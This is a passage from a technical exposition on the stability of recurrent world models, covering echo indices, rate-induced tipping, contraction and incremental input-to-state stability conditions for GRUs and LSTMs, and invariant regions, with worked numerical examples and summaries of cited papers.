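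A finite record of the inputs doesn't determine the echo index either. Ceni and colleagues prove that, if every neuron receives some input, changing any bounded input sequence only in the distant past and future can give it an echo index of 1. The proof inserts inputs large enough to erase the network's memory of its starting state. An agent with a limited range of actions may be unable to produce such inputs, so the result may not apply to its world model.

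Tasks often require an echo index above 1. In one experiment by Ceni and colleagues, a network of 500 neurons received two fluctuating signals and two kinds of brief pulse, "on" and "off", each with a probability of 0.01 per step. The network had to remember which pulse had come last and output the first signal if it was "on" and the second if it was "off". After training, Ceni and colleagues removed the pulses, kept the signals running, and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two responses, one for "on" and one for "off".

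The test supports an echo index of 2 but doesn't prove it, because 100 states are very few in 500 dimensions and the test could have missed a third response with a small basin. A world model also needs the ability to respond to the same inputs in more than one way if, for example, an agent must pick up a key before a door will open. The same later actions should lead to different predictions depending on whether the agent picked up the key, but in a model with the echo state property, the predictions could differ only while the model's fading memory of the pick-up lasts.

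### How closely the state follows a moving fixed point

If the action changes only a little at each step, the fixed point of the frozen map moves a little too, and the state chases it. Write p_t for the fixed point of the frozen map for a_t. Suppose every frozen map brings states closer to its fixed point by at least a factor ρ < 1, measured in the same norm for all actions, and suppose p_t moves by at most δ per step. Let d_t be the distance from x_{t+1}, the state just after the model has applied a_t, to p_t. Since f(p_t, a_t) = p_t,

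d_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − f(p_t, a_t)‖ ≤ ρ‖x_t − p_t‖

The state x_t was within d_{t−1} of the previous fixed point, which lies within δ of the new one, so

d_t ≤ ρ(d_{t−1} + δ)

Applying this n times gives

d_{t+n} ≤ ρⁿd_t + δ(ρ + ρ² + ... + ρⁿ)

The first term fades and the sum approaches ρ/(1 − ρ), so the state ends within ρδ/(1 − ρ) of the fixed point of the action just applied. Just before each step, its distance from the fixed point of the next action is at most δ/(1 − ρ). Ceni and colleagues use almost the same recursion to show that a stable fixed point becomes a stable response when the input varies slightly around a constant value.

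The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a linear model whose fixed point moves steadily in one direction reaches the bound exactly. In that model, the lag equals the distance the fixed point moves in ρ/(1 − ρ) steps, which is 1 step for ρ = 0.5, 9 for ρ = 0.9 and 99 for ρ = 0.99.

Slow directions can increase the lag in two ways, because the state takes longer to approach the fixed point and the factor 1/(1 − λ) found earlier makes the fixed point move further. In the linear model x_{t+1} = λx_t + a_t, if a rises by 0.001 per step, the state eventually lags the fixed point by 0.001λ/(1 − λ)², which is 0.09 for λ = 0.9 and 9.9 for λ = 0.99. If a GRU is slow only because its update gates are nearly closed, its fixed point does not move further.

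The maps for all actions must contract in the same norm. Eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude guarantee only that each frozen map contracts near its fixed point in some norm, which may differ between actions. A step that reduces the distance between two states in one norm can increase it in another.

### A moving fixed point in a trained network

Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, measured this kind of tracking in a Continuous Thought Machine, which is an image classifier, not a world model, and has no actions. The network updates 4,096 neurons over 50 internal steps, or ticks, while shifting its attention around a single image. The changing input to each update is the network's own memory of earlier ticks, which is closer to a closed loop than to a preset action sequence.

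Hannagan froze the memory at chosen ticks, so that the update became the same map at every step, and applied that map repeatedly. The state settled for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. Another 3,456 runs, started from random states or from other images' states, all reached the same fixed point as the original run, so there was no sign of a second basin.

At the fixed points, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues (the spectral radius) had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. The largest singular value, which is the most that one step can stretch a small displacement, had a median of 3.2. A displacement can therefore grow before it dies away. For example, a matrix with rows (0.15, 3.2) and (0, 0.15) takes a displacement of (0, 1) to lengths of about 3.2, 0.96 and 0.22 in three steps. A test with random directions gave an average stretch of about 0.07 and would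 have missed this growth.

Hannagan then compared each state with the fixed points of nearby ticks. The mean distance was 5.9 to the previous tick's fixed point, 41.4 to the current tick's, and 40.7 to the one from two ticks before. The state therefore trails the moving fixed point by one tick. Part of this lag arises because the comparison is made before the network applies the current tick's map. But the mean distance of only 5.9 shows that a single update moves the state most of the way to the new fixed point.

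The tracking bound gives similar figures. The fixed point moved by a median of 37 per tick, and one update multiplied the distance to it by a median of 0.11. With these values for δ and ρ, the bound is 4.6 after the update and 42 before it. The agreement is partly luck, because a true bound needs the largest values instead of medians. It also needs a common norm, which cannot be the Euclidean one because there is a singular value of 3.2.

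The results come from a single trained network. An untrained version also had attracting fixed points but stretched no displacement, so training added the stretching. These results don't establish whether training does the same to an RSSM, and an RSSM's GRU will often settle much more slowly than this network.

### Rate-induced tipping

The tracking bound assumes that the maps contract wherever the state goes. If they contract only within a basin, a state that lags too far behind the moving attractor will leave the basin. This is called rate-induced tipping. The state stops following the attractor because the input changes too fast, even though the attractor exists throughout.

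Suppose the action carries the attractor along with it:

f(x, a) = a + 0.9(x − a) if |x − a| < 1

Every action a, when held constant, has a stable fixed point at x = a, with ρ = 0.9. The basin of this point extends a distance of 1 to either side, and states further away go to some other attractor. An analyst who followed the fixed point from action to action would find no bifurcation.

Now let the action rise by r at every step, starting with the state at the fixed point. If e_t = a_t − x_t is the lag before each step, then

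e_{t+1} = 0.9e_t + r

and the lag approaches 10r. It stays below 1 if r is at most 0.1. Any faster drift that continues long enough leaves the state outside the basin.

| Rise per step | Lag | Total rise when the state leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | approaches 0.5 | never leaves |
| 0.09 | approaches 0.9 | never leaves |
| 0.11 | passes 1 after 23 changes | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | passes 1 after 7 changes | 1.4 |
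| 0.5 | passes 1 after 3 changes | 1.5 |

An agent can therefore move the action by 100 at 0.09 per step without causing tipping, but not by 1.4 at 0.2 per step. Limiting how fast the action changes would prevent the tipping here, but limiting its range would not.

Much of the theory of tipping concerns continuous time. Kiers (2019), in *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, develops it for maps whose input moves smoothly from one constant value to another. If a fixed point stays stable along the way, exactly one solution starts from it in the distant past. Kiers proves that this solution ends at the corresponding final fixed point if the input changes slowly enough, though the theorem gives no threshold speed. Kiers defines rate-induced tipping as the solution's failure to reach that final fixed point at some speed.

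One of Kiers's examples is a smooth version of the case above, f(x, a) = 2y/(1 + y²)² + a with y = x − a. It has two stable fixed points, one 0.64 above a and the other 0.64 below. The input at step n is a = tanh(rn), which rises from −1 to 1 at a speed set by r. The state follows the upper point when r = 0.2 but drops to the lower one when r = 0.5.

Measuring the state relative to a explains the difference. In these coordinates, a steady rise of r per step subtracts r from the state each time, exactly as a held input would, and the upper fixed point vanishes in a fold when r reaches 0.207. The largest single rise in Kiers's example is 0.197 in the slow case and 0.462 in the fast one. Rate-induced tipping under a steady drift is thus an ordinary fold, though it can't be seen by examining only the frozen maps. The fold also leaves a ghost, so just above the critical drift the state may appear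 to keep up with a for many steps before it falls behind.

Maps can tip in ways that one-dimensional continuous systems cannot. Another of Kiers's examples uses

f(x, a) = 0.25(y² − y) + a, again with y = x − a

Under a held action, the stable fixed point is at x = a and its basin runs from a − 4 to a + 5. Suppose the state rests at 0 under a = 0. Switching to a = 3 and holding it is safe because 0 lies in the new basin. The state goes through 6, 4.5 and 3.19 on its way to 3. If the agent instead applies a = 3 for one step and returns to a = 0, the state is at 6, outside the basin for a = 0, and it grows without limit. Two steps of a = 3 would have been safe, since 4.5 is inside that basin. Switching can therefore fail even when each action's attractor lies in the other's basin, because a map can jump over points that a continuous path would have to cross.

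For the same reason, the length of a time step can change which fixed point a system ends up at. Kiers describes a continuous system that follows its fixed point under a fast-changing input. When the input is instead held constant over each unit of time, the resulting map tips to a different fixed point. World models of physical systems also hold each action constant for a whole step, so a result for one frame rate may not apply at another.

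Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, show that testing a slow change that works and a fast one that fails, then narrowing the gap, can fail to find a safe speed. They shift a piecewise-linear map along with its input, as in the cases above, and move the input from −2 to 2 as 2 tanh(rn). The state always keeps up for r below about 0.771 and always tips for r above about 1.073. In between, the two outcomes alternate on a fractal set. At r = 0.96243528753, adding 10^−9 to r changed the outcome.

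The cause is a fractal basin boundary, near which the state moves chaotically for a while before it goes one way or the other. Wang and colleagues designed that map to show this behaviour, but they also found it in the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example. If a trained model has such boundaries, only the lowest critical rate is a usable safety limit, and a few successful tests at higher rates are weak evidence that those rates are safe. Their definition also counts a state as keeping up if it strays far and eventually returns, but straying that far could still ruin a short rollout.

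Kiers gives a condition that rules out tipping no matter how fast the input changes. Each frozen map must send a region around its fixed point into itself. These regions may grow but not shrink over time, and the largest must lie inside the final basin. The state can then never leave them.

A network can lose track of a moving input by responding too slowly, as well as by leaving a basin. Fung and Fukai (2018), in *Discrete-attractor-like Tracking in Continuous Attractor Neural Networks*, simulated a network in which a bump of activity marks a location and follows a moving stimulus. The bump kept up steadily with a slow stimulus, but surged and lagged in a regular rhythm behind a faster one. At still higher speeds, the activity almost vanished because the network could not respond in time.

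### When slow points matter more than attractors

An attractor shapes the trajectory only if the state gets close to it before the action changes. The state covers 90 per cent of the distance to a fixed point in 2 steps along a direction with eigenvalue 0.15, 22 steps with 0.9 and 230 steps with 0.99. If a player changes joystick direction every few frames, the state will get close to the attractors in a model with eigenvalues around 0.15, but will barely move towards them in a model with eigenvalues around 0.99.

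In that case the state responds to an average of the actions. Give the one-neuron model an update gate of 0.99, as a GRU unit might have:

x_{t+1} = 0.99x_t + 0.01 tanh(2x_t + a_t)

Under a = 1 the only fixed point is 0.995, and under a = −1 it is −0.995. From x = 0.6, 50 steps of a = 1 move the state to about 0.75, and 50 steps of a = −1 move it to about 0.34. If the agent alternates between the two actions, the state repeatedly rises by 0.0038 and falls by 0.0040, so after 50 steps it is still at 0.594. It takes about 400 steps to fall to 0.55 and then keeps drifting towards zero, which is not a fixed point under either action.

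Searching either frozen map for slow points would not single out 0.6, where the state moves slowly because the two pushes nearly cancel. An analyst who expects rapid switching could average the step over the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, and look for states where this average is small. This works only if each single step is small. The result also depends on the weights, so it describes typical behaviour but doesn't establish how the state behaves under other action sequences.

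The single neuron of Ceni and colleagues behaves similarly at w = 0.01. Only about 7 per cent of its inputs are weak enough for the frozen map to have two stable fixed points. The state still keeps moving between the places where those two points would be, because each input lasts for one step and the neuron takes far longer to settle.

Networks that do well on memory tasks may tend towards this slow regime. *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations* (2026) studies random recurrent networks under a given input, using the maximal Lyapunov exponent along the driven trajectory. This exponent is the average rate at which a tiny displacement grows or shrinks as the network receives inputs. It describes the stability of an entire solution, as eigenvalues do for a fixed point. Performance peaked where the exponent was close to zero, so displacements barely shrank.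 The recurrent weights in these networks were random, and a world model trained end to end could end up in a different regime.

Slowness also gives a modest guarantee that holds for every action sequence. Suppose that within a distance R of some state, no admissible action moves the state by more than s in one step. Starting from the centre of this neighbourhood, the state needs at least R/s steps to leave it. With R = 0.1 and s = 0.001, that is 100 steps, more than six times the length of a Dreamer agent's imagined sequences. A small q at one point under one held action does not establish the condition, which must hold for all admissible actions throughout the neighbourhood.

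## Contraction, which gives one response to every action sequence

The tracking bound in the previous section assumed that every frozen map pulls states together in the same norm. Some models do this across their whole state space, and their behaviour is much simpler than anything described so far. A model is contracting if there is a norm and a number ρ < 1 such that

‖f(x, a) − f(y, a)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖

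for every pair of states x and y and every admissible action a. Both the norm and ρ must be the same for all actions.

### Why there is only one response

Suppose the state space is closed and no two states in it are more than D apart. If the action is held at a, any two fixed points p and q satisfy ‖p − q‖ = ‖f(p, a) − f(q, a)‖ ≤ ρ‖p − q‖, which is possible only if p = q. A fixed point always exists, because each step of a trajectory is at most ρ times as long as the step before, so the trajectory converges to a fixed point. Since there is only one, every trajectory converges to it, and its basin is the whole state space.

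A similar argument applies when the action changes over time. Two trajectories that receive the same actions are at most ρⁿD apart after n steps. Two entire solutions for the same action sequence have no first step, so the distance between them at any time is at most ρⁿD for every n and must be zero. Manjunath and Jaeger proved that at least one entire solution exists, so each sequence has exactly one response. The echo index is therefore 1 for every admissible sequence, including untested ones.

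Control engineers usually work with a slightly weaker property, incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS. Start the model at x₀ with actions a_t, and again at y₀ with actions b_t. The model is δISS if the two states after k steps always satisfy

‖x_k − y_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − y₀‖, k) + γ(max ‖a_t − b_t‖)

where β fades to zero as k grows, and γ is zero when the two action sequences are the same and grows with the difference between them. Unlike contraction, δISS lets two states move apart for a while before they converge. A contracting model is δISS if a change of one unit in the action changes the next state by at most some fixed amount ℓ. In that case β is ρ^k‖x₀ − y₀‖, and γ is the largest action difference times ℓ/(1 − ρ).

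*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) explains why engineers want δISS. They can't measure a network's hidden state, so they have to guess its starting value, and under δISS the effect of a wrong guess fades over time.

Both properties concern preset action sequences. A policy that chooses actions from the state can restore multistability. For example, the linear model x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + a_t contracts with ρ = 0.5, but under the policy a = tanh(2x) it has stable fixed points at 1.999 and −1.999, because the action always has the same sign as the state. A proof of contraction therefore does not show that closed-loop rollouts from different states will converge.

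### Why stable fixed points are not enough

Small eigenvalues at every fixed point of every frozen map do not guarantee contraction. Two linear maps give a counterexample. Action 1 multiplies the state by the matrix A, with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and action 2 multiplies it by B, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0).

If the agent repeats A, the state goes from (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and then to (0, 0). Repeating B also brings it to zero in two steps. All the eigenvalues are 0, so both fixed points are as stable as possible by that measure. But if the agent alternates the two actions, A sends (0, 1) to (2, 0) and B sends that to (0, 4). The state grows fourfold every two steps, so an initial error of 0.001 in that direction exceeds 1,000 after 20 steps.

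A GRU can come close to this behaviour. Suppose its update gates are almost fully open and the candidate's recurrent weights U have rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). If one action closes the first unit's reset gate and the other action closes the second unit's, the two frozen maps are approximately tanh(Ah) and tanh(Bh). Each of these tanh maps sends every state to the origin in two steps. When the actions alternate, the state settles into switching between (0.958, 0) and (0, 0.958), or between their negatives. Alternation therefore has two stable responses, even though each frozen map has only one attractor.

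The quantity that detects this is the joint spectral radius, the fastest average growth per step that any ordering of the matrices can produce. For a set of matrices it is the limit, as k grows, of

(largest norm of any product of k matrices from the set)^{1/k}

The joint spectral radius of A and B is exactly 2. Alternating them can multiply a vector's length by 4 every two steps, and no sequence can do better because neither matrix more than doubles a vector's length. If we replace both 2s in the matrices with 0.9, the joint spectral radius falls to 0.9 and every sequence shrinks every vector toward zero, although the eigenvalues of A and B are 0 in both cases.

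The joint spectral radius is below 1 exactly when every matrix in the set contracts in one shared norm. The radius is hard to compute in general, so analysts usually look for such a norm directly. They often try a weighted sum of squares, p₁x₁² + p₂x₂². A function that decreases under every action is called a common Lyapunov function. The weighted sum decreases under A if p₂ > 4p₁ and under B if p₁ > 4p₂, but no positive weights satisfy both conditions.

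A nonlinear model contracts if its state space is convex and, in a single norm, its Jacobians at every state under every action have norm at most ρ < 1. The Jacobians at the fixed points are only a small part of that set.

### Tests for networks without gates

Proposition 4.6 of the paper that introduced the echo index gives two ways to meet this requirement. Both apply to networks such as x_{t+1} = tanh(Wx_t + Ba_t) and use the Euclidean norm.

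One way to guarantee contraction is to keep the recurrent weights small. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so if the largest singular value of W is below 1, the network contracts under any input. If the network's output feeds back into its state, W has to include that feedback, which is why the proposition refers to effective recurrent weights.

The other way allows recurrent weights of any size but requires large inputs. A strong input pushes a neuron to the flat end of tanh, where the previous state barely affects it. In the one-neuron model x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t + a_t), the slope is below 1 from every starting state once |a| exceeds 2.88, and at |a| = 4 it is at most 0.14. Every neuron must receive such an input at every step, so the proposition excludes inputs whose weighted sum is close to zero for any neuron. A world model whose actions pushed every neuron this far would remember very little,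 because each new action would overwrite most of the state.

The singular-value test rejects many networks that do contract. In *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022) use a weighted norm instead and prove that their test is less conservative than several earlier ones. A tanh network passes if there is a diagonal matrix P with positive entries such that WᵀPW − P is negative definite. The input doesn't affect the test because it is added inside tanh, so it cancels when we subtract the tanh arguments for two states that receive the same input.

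When W is the matrix A above, for instance, the largest singular value is 2. But if we measure distance by d₁² + 5d₂², where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the two neurons, each step reduces the distance by at least 20 per cent, to at most 4d₂². The network is therefore δISS for all inputs. A computer can search for P efficiently, but the test doesn't cover networks in which gates multiply signals together.

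### A condition for GRUs

*On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) derives a stability condition for GRUs. The condition uses the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry for a state and the largest row sum of absolute values for a matrix. It covers every starting state and every input sequence with entries between −1 and 1. These inputs include joystick actions encoded as a single 1 among zeros.

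The derivation is easiest to follow with the GRU notation from earlier, where m is the update gate, r the reset gate and c the candidate. If two states h and h′ receive the same action, the difference between their successors is

m ⊙ (h − h′) + (1 − m) ⊙ (c − c′) + (m − m′) ⊙ (h′ − c′)

The three terms are the old difference that the gate keeps, the difference between the candidates, and the effect of the two states having different gate values. Let U_r and U_m be the recurrent weights of the two gates, and let r̄, m̄ and c̄ be upper bounds on the gates and the candidate. For a gate, the bound is the sigmoid function applied to the largest row sum of its input weights, recurrent weights and bias together. For the candidate, tanh replaces the sigmoid. A sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the differences shrink at every step if

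‖U‖(¼‖U_r‖ + r̄) < 1 − ¼‖U_m‖(1 + c̄)/(1 − m̄)

A one-unit GRU provides a numerical check. Its candidate has a weight of 0.5 on the action and 0.5 on the state, its reset gate has weights of 0.3 and 0.2, its update gate has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and it has no biases. Then r̄ = 0.622, m̄ = 0.731 and c̄ = 0.762. The left side of the condition is 0.336 and the right side is 0.836, so the condition holds, and the three terms sum to ρ = 0.87.

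Now add a bias of 2 to the update gate, so that the unit keeps more of its old value. This raises m̄ to 0.953 and lowers the right side to 0.071, and the GRU fails. It does still contract, though. The condition combines the sigmoid's steepest slope, ¼, which occurs when the gate is at 0.5, with a nearly closed gate, where the actual slope m(1 − m) is tiny. If we use the actual slope in the Jacobian, the requirement becomes

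‖U‖(¼‖U_r‖ + r̄) + m̄(1 + c̄)‖U_m‖ < 1

The left side is now 0.504, and the GRU contracts with ρ = 0.976.

The original condition is harder to meet in larger networks. Since r̄ is at least ½, the condition can hold only if the absolute values in every row of U sum to less than 2. In a fully connected GRU with 8,192 units, the average absolute weight would have to be below 0.00025. A common random initialisation gives an average of about 0.0055 and row sums of about 45. The row sum treats all these weights as if they had effects in the same direction, although most of their effects cancel.

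Bonassi and colleagues tested the condition on a much smaller network, with three layers of seven units each, trained to predict two water levels in a simulated system of four tanks fed by two pumps. They added to the training loss a penalty for violating the condition. The network trained with this penalty scored 97.05 per cent on their measure of fit, against 97.21 per cent for a network trained without it, and took 640 passes through the data to train instead of 383. The condition is met when a value computed from the network's weights is below zero, and for the network trained without the penalty that value was above 3,000.

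That large number is weak evidence of instability, because a row sum of 8 in the update gate is enough to make 1/(1 − m̄) almost 3,000. The nearly equal fit is encouraging, but the tanks themselves appeared to be δISS in simulations, so the penalty pushed the network towards a property that the real system seemed to have already. Bonassi and colleagues note the same limit. Their result gives no reason to expect an equally small loss of fit on a task that needs permanent memory.

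A contracting GRU is not enough to guarantee that an RSSM has one response to every action sequence. The contraction condition compares two states that receive the same stochastic state z, so it omits the effect of h on the next h through z. If z is the most probable class, it jumps when that class changes. Two states on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close and still have clearly different successors, so no value of ρ can bound the full update unless the jump has no effect on the GRU's output. A proof would have to replace z with something smooth, such as the class probabilities, and account for its slope.

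### LSTMs and recent attempts to loosen the conditions

An LSTM has a cell state s, a forget gate p, an input gate i, an output gate o and a candidate g:

s_{t+1} = p ⊙ s_t + i ⊙ g

h_{t+1} = o ⊙ tanh(s_{t+1})

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, prove that a layer is input-to-state stable if

p̄ + ī‖R_g‖ < 1

where R_g contains the candidate's recurrent weights and bars again mark upper bounds. The result covers all inputs within a stated range and uses the infinity norm. But input-to-state stability (ISS, without the δ) guarantees only that bounded inputs keep the state bounded.

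An LSTM unit can satisfy this condition and still store a bit indefinitely. In one example, the forget and output gates are fixed at 0.5, the candidate is fixed at tanh(3), and the input gate is the sigmoid of 20h − 5. Since R_g = 0, the left side of the condition is 0.5. The unit still has stable fixed points at s = 0.016 and s = 1.97, whatever actions the agent takes.

Splitting the differences as for the GRU gives a condition that does guarantee one response. Let S = īḡ/(1 − p̄), which bounds the cell state if it starts within that bound, and let

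α = ¼‖R_p‖S + ¼‖R_i‖ḡ + ī‖R_g‖

After one step, the differences in s and h are at most the old differences multiplied by the matrix with rows (p̄, α) and (ōp̄, ōα + ¼‖R_o‖). The LSTM is contracting in a suitably weighted norm if both eigenvalues of this matrix are below 1 in absolute value. The unit that stores a bit should fail this condition, because a contracting LSTM can't store one, and it does fail, with a larger eigenvalue of 2.99. De Carli and colleagues credit Terzi and colleagues with earlier conditions for both ISS and δISS in the Euclidean norm.

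De Carli and colleagues tested their ISS-trained LSTM on an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles. It predicted temperatures better than a physics-based model, a GRU trained for ISS, and ordinary LSTMs and GRUs. Their ISS condition involves fewer weights than the earlier one, which makes training easier, but it isn't always looser. The earlier condition multiplied the second term by ō, which is below 1. In a one-unit network, where the two norms coincide, the lack of this factor makes the new condition stricter.

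Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, attribute the conservatism of the GRU conditions to worst-case norm bounds. More precise methods exist for networks that alternate linear maps with fixed nonlinear functions, but the multiplications in a GRU's gates do not fit that form, so Hilgert and Schwung changed the gates. Their modified network matched GRUs and LSTMs in accuracy on a NASA benchmark, and a computer can check its stability by solving a set of matrix inequalities. The check establishes global asymptotic stability, meaning that every trajectory of the control loop they study approaches one equilibrium. This property is weaker than δISS, and the result does not carry over to an ordinary GRU.

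### The conflict with memory

The earlier key-and-door example showed that a model with only one response to each action sequence remembers a past event only until the event's effect on the hidden state fades. In a contracting model, ρ limits how long this can take. Suppose one agent unlocks a door and another leaves it locked, and both then take the same actions without seeing the lock again. The difference between their hidden states is multiplied by at most ρ at every step. At ρ = 0.9, at most about 3 × 10^−5 of the difference remains after 100 steps.

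Slower contraction preserves the fact for longer, but it also preserves errors. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the errors can accumulate to ε/(1 − ρ). The table assumes that the two hidden states start 2 apart, the largest distance a GRU's range allows in the infinity norm, and remain distinguishable until they are 0.01 apart.

| ρ | Difference left after 100 steps | Steps until the fact is lost | Largest accumulated error |
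|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 51 | 10ε |
| 0.99 | 37% | 528 | 100ε |
| 0.999 | 90% | 5,296 | 1,000ε |

If ρ is below 1, the fact cannot last indefinitely. A model can contract and still have a very long memory, as a GRU with nearly closed update gates may, but the proof is then of little use for a short rollout. At ρ = 0.999, a 15-step rollout is guaranteed to remove only 1.5 per cent of an initial difference.

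A contracting model also misrepresents unstable environments. If one pole leans slightly left of vertical and another leans slightly right, they will fall in opposite directions under the same actions. A contracting model would predict that they end up together, so an accurate model of this task has to let nearby states separate. A model with permanent memory or realistic instability therefore cannot contract over its whole state space, though it may still contract within particular regions.

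### World models designed for stability

*Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GRU in DreamerV3 with a mostly linear update designed to control how long each part of the state persists. The deterministic state consists of pairs of numbers. At each step, the linear part rotates each pair and multiplies its length by a radius learned within preset limits. The model then adds a term for the action, a bilinear term that multiplies the action and the state, and a term for the stochastic state. Finally, it squashes the result with a scaled tanh.

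In the Euclidean norm, the linear part multiplies distances by at most the largest radius. Li and colleagues prove that if two rollouts share their actions, each step multiplies the difference between them by at most

κ = largest radius + L

and then adds the effects of differing stochastic states and modelling errors. Here L is the most by which the bilinear term can amplify a difference in the region that the model visits. The result covers any shared action sequence for which that L holds. But the design limits only the radius. In a drone-navigation model with a learned radius of 0.881, κ is below 1 only if L is below 0.119. Li and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved global stability.

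This is the same gap that the matrices A and B illustrate. Before squashing, each held action multiplies the deterministic state by its own matrix, which is the sum of a linear part and a bilinear part that depends on the action. The design does not guarantee that the joint spectral radius of these matrices stays below 1. The agent also relies most on the bilinear part, since removing it cut the drone's success rate to 8.8 per cent in one test scene.

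Koopman Dreamer outperformed DreamerV3 on eight of nine simulated control tasks and reached the target in 73.8 per cent of 240 drone flights, against 53.8 per cent for DreamerV3. Li and colleagues also trained six versions with different radii and ran each for 64 steps without observations. The smallest radius, 0.849, gave the lowest error in the latent state, but the errors in predicted laser-range and velocity data were lowest at 0.881, and those in the target's relative position and the reward were lowest at 0.943. At 1.026, the latent error was more than 40 times its value at 0.943.

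This fits the conflict between contraction and memory. On its own, a linear part with radius 0.849 leaves 0.003 per cent of an initial difference after 64 steps, while one with radius 0.943 leaves 2.3 per cent. The exact best radius is uncertain because only one model was trained per setting, but the jump in error at radii above 1 is too large to be due to chance.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, make a stronger claim, that their model has provably stable transitions over rollouts of any length. For each action, the model applies the same transformer block several times:

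h ← Āh + B̄e + R(h, e)

where e encodes the action and the previous state, and R stands for the transformer's nonlinear operations. Ā is diagonal, and its construction keeps every entry between 0 and 1. It therefore contracts in the Euclidean and infinity norms alike, and it is the same for every action.

The guarantee does not cover R, which has no similar limit. For example, if Ā = 0.5 and R(h) = 2 tanh(h), a single variable has stable fixed points near 4 and −4. If R(h) = 0.8h instead, the variable grows by 30 per cent at every pass. The further transformer layers that process the state before and after the loop have no bound either. Training penalises large movements of the state but does not rule them out, and even a strict limit on how far one state moves would not make two states approach each other. The paper's argument therefore proves neither contraction nor boundedness for the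 full model.

Lu and colleagues tested it on sequences of up to five actions in two text-based environments. In one, ScienceWorld, its predictions matched the outcome exactly in 67.2 per cent of cases after one action and 68.4 per cent after five. Errors did not build up over five steps, but that is too few to say much about long rollouts.

### Training for agreement over many steps

Another approach keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the model's multi-step predictions to match the latent states it computes from real observations. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, tested whether this training makes the latent dynamics contract. They varied the weight on the loss that compares predicted and computed latent states, at horizons from 1 to 20 steps, in a small GRU-based model.

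Bhand and Joshi take 240 random pairs of latent states, run both members of each pair for 20 steps under the same actions, and divide the final Euclidean distance by the initial one. They report the 95th percentile of these ratios, so one pair in 20 may have a larger ratio. The actions are sampled at random, and a planner could find actions that give larger ratios. Bhand and Joshi state that a value below 1 does not prove contraction. A value above 1 does not rule it out either, because the states may approach each other in a different norm or after more than 20 steps.

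On videos of moving digits, which involve no actions, the ratio fell from 4.96 to 1.01 as the weight rose from 0 to 0.8, and prediction error halved. Four of six training runs ended with a ratio below 1, but no run with actions did. On a pendulum task the ratio fell from 2.51 to 1.74, which is still an average expansion of 2.8 per cent per step. On a pole-balancing task it rose from 2.96 to 3.17. Expansion may be correct for pole balancing, since nearly upright poles do move apart.

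Bhand and Joshi suggest that action-like disturbances explain the difference. When they injected noise into the video model during training, the ratio rose roughly linearly with the noise level. They then assigned each control task an effective noise level and used it to predict the task's ratio. The prediction for pole balancing was 3.1, close to the measured value, but the prediction for the pendulum was 2.2, while the measured value was 1.74. These two tasks give little support for a general law, since the pendulum falls well off the line.

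Lower expansion did not improve planning either. On the pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, a simple planner averaged −713 with models trained without the multi-step loss and −756 with models trained with the loss at a weight of 0.8. Each average comes from only three training runs, so the loss may not have hurt planning, but there is no sign that it helped.

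## Invariant regions that hold for every admissible action sequence

A model that contracts over its whole state space eventually forgets everything, but one that contracts only inside certain regions can keep a memory if no admissible action moves the state out of its region. Checking a single step of the model is enough to show that a region is invariant. If every admissible action sends every state in the region back into it, no sequence of admissible actions can take the state out.

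### One response per region

Theorem 4.1 of Ceni and colleagues combines invariance with contraction. Let Q be a closed, bounded and convex region (convex means it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Suppose no admissible input takes the state out of Q, and the Jacobian has norm at most μ < 1 at every state in Q under every admissible input. Then every admissible sequence has exactly one entire solution in Q. If that solution stays away from the edge of Q, it is one of the stable responses that the echo index counts.

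The proof restricts the argument for globally contracting models to Q. Because Q is convex, the bound on the Jacobian holds along the line segment between any two states in Q. Q is also invariant, so both states are still in Q at the next step. Ceni and colleagues use the Euclidean norm, but any norm works if it is the same for all inputs.

Checking that a region is invariant can take little calculation, as in the one-neuron model x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t + a_t), where each a_t can take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. Let Q be the interval from 0.75 to 1. Starting in Q, the smallest possible next state is tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, from x_t = 0.75 and a_t = −0.5, and the largest is tanh(2.5) ≈ 0.987, from x_t = 1 and a_t = 0.5. Both lie inside Q, so Q is invariant. The derivative of x_{t+1} with respect to x_t is 2(1 − x_{t+1}²), which is at most 2(1 − 0.762²) ≈ 0.84 on Q. By symmetry, the interval from −1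 to −0.75 has the same properties.

For every sequence, each interval therefore contains exactly one response. A neuron that starts in one of these intervals keeps its sign forever, so it stores one bit that no sequence within this range can erase.

The two intervals also show why Q has to be convex. Their union is closed, bounded and invariant, and the derivative is at most 0.84 throughout, yet it contains two responses. The line segment from a high state to a low one leaves the union and crosses the gap between the intervals, where the map pushes states apart.

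### When the extreme held inputs are the worst case

In this neuron, a larger state or a larger input always gives a larger next state. So if one trajectory starts at or above another and always receives inputs at least as large, it stays at or above the other. Holding *a* at −0.5 therefore gives the lowest trajectory from any starting state, and holding it at 0.5 gives the highest.

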